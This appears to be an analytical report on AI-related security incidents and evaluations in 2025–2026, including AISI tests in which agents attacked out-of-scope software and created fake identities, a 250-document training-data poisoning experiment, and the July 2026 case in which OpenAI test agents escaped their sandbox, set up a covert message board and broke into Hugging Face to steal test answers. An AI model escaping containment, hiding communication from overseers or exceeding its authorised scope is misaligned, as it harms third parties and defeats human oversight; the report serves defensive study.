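AISI told the agents to attack in these tests, but a frontier developer also needs to know what its own agents might attack without being told to. In July 2026, AISI said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating here means taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret, because some successes may come from routes that the testers had ruled out. Developers rely on their agents to follow such rules, though a criminal would have no reason to follow them.

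In September 2026, AISI tested for a more serious form of this behaviour in a simulation that gave models a security task with a limited scope and checked whether they attacked software outside that scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

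AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate filters meant to block this kind of activity. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore measures how the model behaves without those filters, and customers using the public version should see a lower rate. The figure is still relevant to developers because their staff often test models before all the safeguards are in place.

Unclear instructions explain only part of the result. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Developers could remove this ambiguity by making automated replies refuse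 any request to go beyond the agreed scope.

The experiment's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. It might have attacked more freely because it believed nobody could be harmed, or less freely because it suspected a test. AISI thinks it "possible" that Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation. During an earlier AISI test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which is one reason to take this possibility seriously.

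OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, gives a more favourable picture. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are compatible with AISI's findings because OpenAI's simulation used its staff's coding work, while AISI gave the model security work, in which attacking things can look like part of the job. A developer should not assume that an agent that behaves well when writing code will also do so when testing networks.

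### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning is more practical when an attacker needs to plant less text. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment on how much is needed. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents.

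The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random words. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger, so the team compared their output with and without the trigger.

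A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so it should have needed over 5,000 documents if success depended on their share of the data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of its training data. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model's behaviour.

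Producing 250 documents is easy, so amateurs as well as states could use this type of attack. But the team chose gibberish because it is harmless and simple to measure, and a real attacker would usually want something more useful. In the models it trained from scratch, the team did not test whether so few documents could teach a model to insert subtle security flaws into code, as in IAPS's scenario. It also did not test models close to the size of today's largest, or show that the backdoor would survive all the further training a commercial model goes through.

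An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. The researchers skipped this step by putting the documents directly into the training data. A filter that removes low-quality text might catch pages of random words. It would have more trouble with working code that contains one deliberate mistake, although such an attack might require more documents. The DeepSeek case suggests that text planted in public sources can reach a real model, but it doesn't show how often filters stop such text.

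As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no follow-up to the experiment. The strongest conclusion from the experiment is that a developer cannot rely on the size of its dataset to dilute poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents needed to put a harmful backdoor in a frontier model is still unknown.

### What a real attacker would still need

The range tests show that current models can carry out long attacks without human help when they start with access to a network and nobody responds. A real attacker would first have to get that access, and then avoid or outpace the security team. Haigh said the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The agent might do better with a person steering it or with better tools.

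The tests also do not measure intent. AISI chose the target and gave the order to attack in its range tests, so a high success rate does not indicate how many criminals or states want to attack a frontier developer. Evidence about intent has to come from real incidents.

Attackers also need a capable model that will carry out their requests. OpenAI's public models have the safeguards that AISI switched off, so an attacker would have to get around them, steal the weights or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if that gap held, open-weight models would match it on cyber tasks between January and April 2027. This estimate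 is rough because AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

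## Incident reports from AI companies, their suppliers and governments

Real incidents show what attackers want when they choose their own targets. In the cases that AI companies and their suppliers disclosed between November 2025 and November 2026, attackers mostly wanted credentials. They often got in indirectly, through software packages and suppliers.

### Software packages

TanStack is a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to Mint's *OpenAI says no user data stolen after supply-chain hackers accessed employee devices*. TanStack publishes its packages through an automated pipeline that caches some files for later runs. According to TanStack's statement in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), the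 attackers used this cache to steal the pipeline's publishing token as the pipeline created it, so they didn't need anyone's password.

*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes malicious packages that carried SLSA attestations, which are signed records of how a project built its software. TanStack's real pipeline had published the packages, so checking their origin would have found nothing wrong.

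The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud credentials, access tokens and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers (InfoQ, 2026). It then added itself to other packages that the victim maintained and republished them. By NewMaxx's count, it had reached at least 169 packages by 12 May. They included software from the French developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, whose tools check the output of language models. Researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had earlier compromised Lightning, a library for training models.

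Outside researchers and contributors noticed the malicious versions of TanStack's npm packages within about 20 minutes, but the malware still infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, the malware reached some of its internal code repositories and copied a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had misused the credentials. OpenAI does not explain how it noticed the infection, but it must have done so within two days of the malicious release.

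The repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could use a certificate to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps.

On 31 March, the automated workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps had already downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library that a North Korean group had compromised. After that, OpenAI sped up work on several controls, including a minimum release age, which stops a package manager from installing very new versions. A one-day wait would probably have avoided packages that outsiders flagged within 20 minutes. But OpenAI was introducing the controls in phases, and the two devices had not yet received the new settings, which the company acknowledges would have prevented the download.

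A simple setting would therefore have done more here than better detection. But waiting also delays security fixes, which the NCSC's Peter Haigh wants organisations to install within hours. A developer can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but attackers can then disguise malware as one.

Stolen credentials can cause harm long after the original attack. In September, the security company CrowdSec said that someone had copied about 170 of its private repositories using a token linked to the TanStack attack. The token belonged to a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). TeamPCP also threatened to leak about 5 gigabytes of Mistral AI's source code and offered it for $25,000. That is a low price if the code contained valuable algorithmic insights, so the code may have been ordinary, or the group may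 have had no buyer who could use it.

NewMaxx reports that the malware could also wipe data when a victim revoked a stolen token. An automated system that revoked tokens before isolating the infected machine might therefore trigger the loss of the machine's data, including evidence of the attack.

Attackers have also begun to hide malware in the settings of AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes attacks on cryptocurrency companies by a suspected North Korean group. Posing as recruiters, the group tricked people into running malicious scripts. Once inside a company, the attackers changed a settings file in its code repositories so that starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, downloaded a backdoor. They named their access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look routine. Engineers at frontier AI developers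 use similar tools, so attackers could easily fool a detector that treats all activity by a coding assistant as normal.

### Suppliers

A company's own monitoring does not cover the data and keys that its suppliers hold. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study activity on the website for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that Mixpanel discovered an intrusion on 9 November 2025 but did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November. The attacker had exported names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, keys or conversations. The data could still help someone write convincing phishing messages to people who build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

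The breaches at Fireworks in October 2026 were more serious. Fireworks is a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it found that an intruder had used its internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys.

On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day, they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026).

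*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the exposed data included billing records and, for a few customers, keys, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. It is less clear which breach exposed which data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, links the unfinished models to the earlier breach. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and other AI-related data under the later one.

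Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, used Fireworks to run some of its AI features. On 2 November, nine days after the intrusion, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had reached a small set of what seemed to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that the attackers had obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant.

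The breach affected less than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and most transcripts did not identify who wrote them. But they contained whatever users had typed, which sometimes included passwords or keys. On 11 November Notion revoked keys for its own API that it had found in affected messages. The attack on a cloud provider had therefore exposed credentials belonging to Notion's customers, because one of that provider's customers supplied Notion.

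Notion's own systems were never breached, so watching them more closely would not have helped. Notion could have limited the damage by giving Fireworks less data or checking what Fireworks kept. Notion says Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain Notion's data, but the notice doesn't explain why Fireworks had the transcripts.

Fireworks was one of many targets. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents in October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. After an alert from Wiz, one platform, Northflank, told customers to assume that all their environment variables had leaked. Another, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

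### Resold access to deployed models

Many of these thieves wanted keys that would let them use AI models at someone else's expense. Google and Mandiant, its incident response business, call this LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the worst cases, the charges reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

Often one group breaks into companies and collects keys, while another resells access to the models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a reseller called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to leading models. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

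Wiz traced the use of one stolen key. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested it with a single call from a home internet address. The same address was used to test keys from several organisations at the same time. Over the next few days the key was used for 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. That rate was more than 5,000 times the highest during the testing period.

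The victim could easily have spotted the heavy use, but only after it had started paying for it. In another case, someone supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. At roughly $125,000 an hour, a six-hour wait for an analyst to read an alert would have cost about $750,000. A hard spending limit on each key would cap the charges without waiting for an analyst.

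The early test calls are harder for a victim to notice. One unexpected call looks like a mistake, and some thieves keep their test requests small to avoid triggering an alert. The model provider can spot these calls more easily because it can see one address trying keys from several customers. Detecting this pattern is a good use for AI-based monitoring at frontier developers and cloud providers, which have records that no single customer can see.

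Resale also weakens a developer's control over who uses its models, because the buyer's requests appear to come from the victim. Banning a known criminal's own account therefore has little effect. The buyer doesn't get the weights, and the model's built-in safeguards still apply. But if the victim belonged to a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work, a stolen key might give the buyer those wider permissions.

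Attackers can also learn from a deployed model without stealing a key. In October 2026, the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the model's record of its intermediate steps, from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this could make it cheaper to train one model on the output of another, which is called distillation. The traces are valuable for this because they contain the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer. Xint's demonstration is not evidence that a rival had used the flaw.

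### Government systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it only in August.

This case differs from the thefts above because OpenAI could record the agent's commands and reasoning. The delay suggests that such records are of limited use unless a person or another AI system reads them soon after the event. The delay also means that a government cannot rely on a developer to tell it promptly when an agent does something it should not, so the government needs telemetry on its own files.

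Intruders can remain in government networks for far longer. In November 2026, Bulgaria announced that it had cut off attackers who had kept covert access to its state administration for five years (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The announcement does not link the operation to AI, and the operation began before today's AI agents existed.

### How long discovery took

| Incident | Interval | Length |
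|---|---|---|
| TanStack | From the malicious release until outsiders noticed | About 20 minutes |
| OpenAI's two devices | From the malicious release to OpenAI's public notice | 2 days |
| Fireworks, later breach | From the intrusion until Fireworks noticed | Same day |
| Fireworks, later breach | From the intrusion until Fireworks confirmed which Notion data was affected | 15 days |
| Mixpanel | From its discovery of the intrusion until OpenAI received the data | 16 days |
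| Medicare files | From the agent's access until OpenAI learned of it | 1 to 3 months |
| Bulgarian government | From the start of covert access until the state cut it off | About 5 years |

These intervals measure different things, so an average would mean little, but they show that detecting an intrusion can be much quicker than working out what it affected. Notion's customers needed a faster investigation, so that they could replace their exposed passwords and keys before someone used them. A faster alert would hardly have helped Notion, because Fireworks noticed the intrusion on the day it happened.

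### Familiar weaknesses, new speed

In November 2026, Google, the FBI and the NCSC each warned that attackers were using AI agents in real intrusions. The agents often run on frameworks built for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. One such framework, ARTEX, coordinates several agents that scan a target, break in and move through the network, adjusting their tactics to how the target responds.

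The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. South Korean financial institutions were among the victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

The NCSC's guidance describes incidents in which agents attacked organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks took services down, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity. The agents let attackers work quickly, persistently and cheaply, but none of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. The NCSC notes that attackers use capable open models or illegal API resellers, so the trade in stolen model access also supplies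 them with AI for further intrusions.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Hindustan Times, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told readers of the report that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems. Google has a commercial interest in the threat, and its companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its own AI defence product. But a company exaggerating the danger would have reason to claim that the methods were new, and the NCSC, which is not selling a rival product, agrees that they are not. Google and the NCSC may have seen some of the same incidents, so their agreement is helpful but not fully independent confirmation.

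Google describes a system called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it. The operator appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers run the whole process without a human in the loop. In its previous report, it had found only partial automation.

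The changed lines in an update help an AI system find the flaw being fixed. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much wider search, as Google explains in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Exploit_agent therefore casts doubt on the assumption behind RAND's update deadlines, that attackers also need time to study a fix. It targeted widely used web applications, so it is not evidence that a developer's specialised systems would be vulnerable. But a frontier developer may run some of those applications too, and an intruder could use one as a starting point.

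Google also reports that known attacks using zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. The August figure does not establish a trend by itself, and the increase could reflect better detection. Google's count alone is not enough to determine how much of the increase comes from AI.

AI also creates extra work for defenders by producing attacks that fail. After the makers of PHP, a language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online, many of them probably written by language models. They did not work, but security researchers had to check them while also looking for real attacks.

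For now, the agents are often easy to notice. Google says their frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traffic and traces in code. Its security team has written detection rules for ARTEX based on behaviour and volume. This supports using automated detection, provided someone can respond before the agents finish.

This reassurance is limited because investigators find noisy attackers more easily than quiet ones, so the attacks they study will look noisier than attacks in general. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet. A more careful operator might have a similar system that nobody has found. Google expects agents to become stealthier, and predicts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its report (between mid-February and mid-May 2027).

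### The missing cases

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights. The closest case in this section is the Fireworks intrusion, in which the attackers reached unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. Nothing indicates that these weights came from a frontier model. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and credentials, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models.

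This is weak evidence that such thefts have not happened. Someone who resells model access leaves the victim with a large bill, while a state that copies weights for its own use has good reason to keep the victim unaware. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it secret to protect an investigation or its reputation. The disclosed cases therefore probably overrepresent criminals who want money relative to spies.

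Victims also write most of the accounts, often before they have finished investigating. When Fireworks disclosed its earlier breach on 9 October, it had found no sign that attackers had reached models or training data. A month later, its updated notice listed datasets and unfinished models as affected. Notion was also told at first that only test data was affected. These companies may have reported honestly what they knew, but "no evidence of access" can mean either that investigators found nothing in thorough records or that the records are incomplete.

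Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that organisations that use AI models need to preserve their own evidence when a supplier has an incident. In its TanStack notice, OpenAI could report what it found on its own systems, but a customer would need its own logs to check whether anyone had used a stolen credential against that customer.

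A small change of wording in an incident report can change who seems to be affected. Techzine reported that the Mixpanel breach did not affect ChatGPT users. In December 2025, OpenAI clarified in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that it had affected a limited number of them, including some who had submitted help requests. OpenAI had already notified those users, but anyone relying on the earlier news coverage would have underestimated the breach's scope.

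## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face used language models to detect and investigate the intrusion. OpenAI received two alerts about its agents in the two weeks before the attack and a third six days after the attack ended. Both companies have since published long accounts, so outsiders can compare what each noticed and when.

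The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through an internal service meant only to supply software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test, and broke in to steal them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

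### A weekend inside the network

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. An animated version, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze.

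| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

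The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. On the Saturday they took an action every 11 seconds on average. At 19:53 UTC they gained full control of one server. At 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, because a shared account had far too much access. If an alert had reached a responder at 19:53, there would have been nearly three hours to stop the agents from gaining those rights.

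The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. This was almost 40 hours after the agents became administrators.

They did little damage with that access. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that appeared to contain ExploitGym and similar challenges, along with their solutions. They also read some search query records. OpenAI reports that they also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gained permission to change source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes.

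The agents' goal partly explains this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom would have had the same access but would not have limited itself to simulating such commands.

### Many weak signals and a late alarm

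Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and credited AI with detecting it. The company uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and said it found the compromise by correlating the resulting signals.

Correlation means looking for events that are unremarkable alone but suspicious together. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers. Each day, 1 per cent read an unusual file, 1 per cent request a new access token and 1 per cent connect to a file-sharing site. Alerting on each event separately would produce about 30 alerts a day. If the events were unrelated, all three would happen on the same server on the same day only about once in three years. Alerting only on the combination would therefore produce almost no false alarms, but would still catch an intruder who did all three on one server. The real gain is smaller because such events are often related. For example, an engineer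 installing new software might cause all three.

A fixed rule can find such a combination only if someone anticipated it and the logs identify each machine or account consistently. A language model depends less on either condition, and can assess, for example, whether a token request fits the job the server was doing.

This was a hard case for any detector. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too weak on its own for anyone to escalate. Most of the agents' actions failed, and Hugging Face explains, in extracts quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that these thousands of failures hid the few steps that worked. But failures can also help a defender, because a legitimate program doesn't usually try thousands of things it lacks permission to do. A detector could therefore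 count refusals instead of treating each one as noise.

The later timeline describes the detection system less favourably. According to noze, it acknowledges that several layers of the security software produced signals, but that the alerts were never rated as severe as they should have been. As a result, nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way.

Taken literally, this conflicts with the first notice. The security team cut the agents off on Monday, so it must have connected enough of the evidence by then. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late, or if it produced an alert that the system ranked too low.

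One of Hugging Face's fixes supports this reading. The company changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". It did not say in its first notice whether the old system paged anyone that weekend, but it would have had little reason to make this change if paging had worked on Saturday night.

AI therefore helped Hugging Face find the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked its agents to it, but there is no good evidence that AI detected the intrusion early. A more capable triage model might not have helped much if the weak point was getting the model's finding to a person's phone.

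SANS recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and servers, because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. Many of RAND's experts had doubted the value of decoys, but they were considering human intruders, who may recognise a decoy or never come across it. The agents in this intrusion collected exposed credentials and tested them, which would have triggered any decoys among them. More capable agents may learn to avoid decoys.

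### Rebuilding the attack from its logs

Hugging Face had some of the attackers' logs as well as its own, whereas investigators usually have only the victim's. It could get them because the agents had used a hijacked server outside the company as their base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's explanation that its team retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion. The team then matched the agents' commands with the company's records of what had happened on its servers.

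Hugging Face used analysis agents running on a language model to go through the log of 17,600 actions. The agents put the events in order, listed every credential the intruders had touched, and collected addresses, file names and other traces that could reveal the same intruders elsewhere. They also separated actions with real effects from distractions. The company says this took hours where it would usually have taken days. At two minutes an action, reading the log by hand would have taken almost 590 hours, or more than a week of full-time work for ten people.

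The list of credentials was the most urgent result, because Hugging Face needed it to know which ones to replace. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the analysts found once they could decode the traffic. The company also replaced other credentials as a precaution, in case the analysts had missed any.

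Language models can misread this kind of evidence. According to SANS, the logs were full of the agents' own commentary and of test code that resembled rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence). An analysis agent could easily mistake a plan for something that had happened. SANS therefore advises victims to rebuild machines from known clean copies instead of trusting a reconstruction of the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers.

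Ordinary records also supported the company's main conclusions about damage, so an error by a language model would not overturn them. Logs of network traffic showed no bulk copying from an internal database, and digital fingerprints showed that nobody had altered the company's published software.

The saving from days to hours is Hugging Face's own estimate, and it covers the analysis of the log rather than the whole investigation. On 16 July the company still did not know whether the agents had reached customer data. It published its detailed answer on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended. The result also depended on having the attackers' logs. A victim without them could still use language models to read its own records, but no model could fill the gaps in those records.

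### Hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with frontier models through commercial APIs, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that they treated analysing an attack the same as launching one.

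The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. It used the model to decode most of the agents' hidden data and to build a tool for browsing their actions. Running the model in-house also meant that the working credentials in the log did not have to leave the company.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards on the attacking models to test their capabilities, while Hugging Face was subject to another company's full safeguards. The refusals it received were not necessarily a mistake, because a criminal who had obtained someone else's malware might also ask a model to decode and explain it, and could do so in identical words. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. To distinguish between such requests, a provider would need to know who was asking, which is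 the purpose of trusted-access programmes.

The company advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A team could test this in an afternoon by giving its usual model the logs from an old intrusion. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because running models is its business.

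### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The agents had been misbehaving for two months. In May, agents in training runs discovered they could leave files for one another in Artifactory, the package service. One wrote a note asking whether any other agent had a file that was missing from its task. Others found the notes and added their own, until the service had become an improvised message board. On 26 May some agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

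An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, has since found signs that the agents were probing Hugging Face in the same month. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes evidence that the agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Two other experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Nobody found evidence that these attempts succeeded.

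OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than the report describes. Their finding is a reason to treat OpenAI's account as incomplete, even though it is long and often unflattering to the company.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

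This decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym tests hacking, so staff would expect its agents to do things that look like hacking. But each agent's task was to attack an assigned target, and neither the message board nor the route through the network was part of that task.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and the monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and added programs that could run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept its data for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

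The software repair was quick and competent, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The repair fixed one flaw, while the agents still had difficult tasks and a habit of looking for outside help. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and had reached the internet again.

### How the companies made the connection

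OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Its third alert came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and responders at first saw no link between the two.

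The companies had already been in contact. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. Neither company knew then that the attack had come from OpenAI. OpenAI dates this message to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July in a timeline based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

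On 20 July, OpenAI's responders went through files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its records. These matches gave OpenAI strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

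Neither company could easily have linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on its own. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but didn't know whose model it was, while OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but had not connected them with a victim. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, comparing records then would have revealed the link three days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before the agents took over the cluster on 19 July.

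In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also stopped ExploitGym. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

### Sensing, judgement and escalation

A defence can fail because nothing detects the activity, because the people who see the signal misread it, or because the right people never hear about it. OpenAI had all three problems at different times.

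| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Response leaders still did not appreciate the message board in early July | Escalation |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep | Staff linked it to a test and let the run continue | Judgement |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed | Staff repaired the service, and tests restarted two days later | Escalation |
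| 11–13 July | No detection while agents were inside Hugging Face | The attack continued until Hugging Face stopped it | Sensing |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity requests | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and found the link the next day | Sensing, because the alert came late |

The categories overlap. On 5 July, for example, staff who knew about the message board might still have restarted the tests. The agents had also controlled Artifactory for over a week before its failure revealed them, so sensing was weak then too.

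The alert of 27 June was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack. It came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The responders already knew about the most worrying behaviour, so more sensors would have added little that day. They needed a rule requiring them to stop a test whose agents had gone beyond their assigned targets, even if the agents were only trying to score well.

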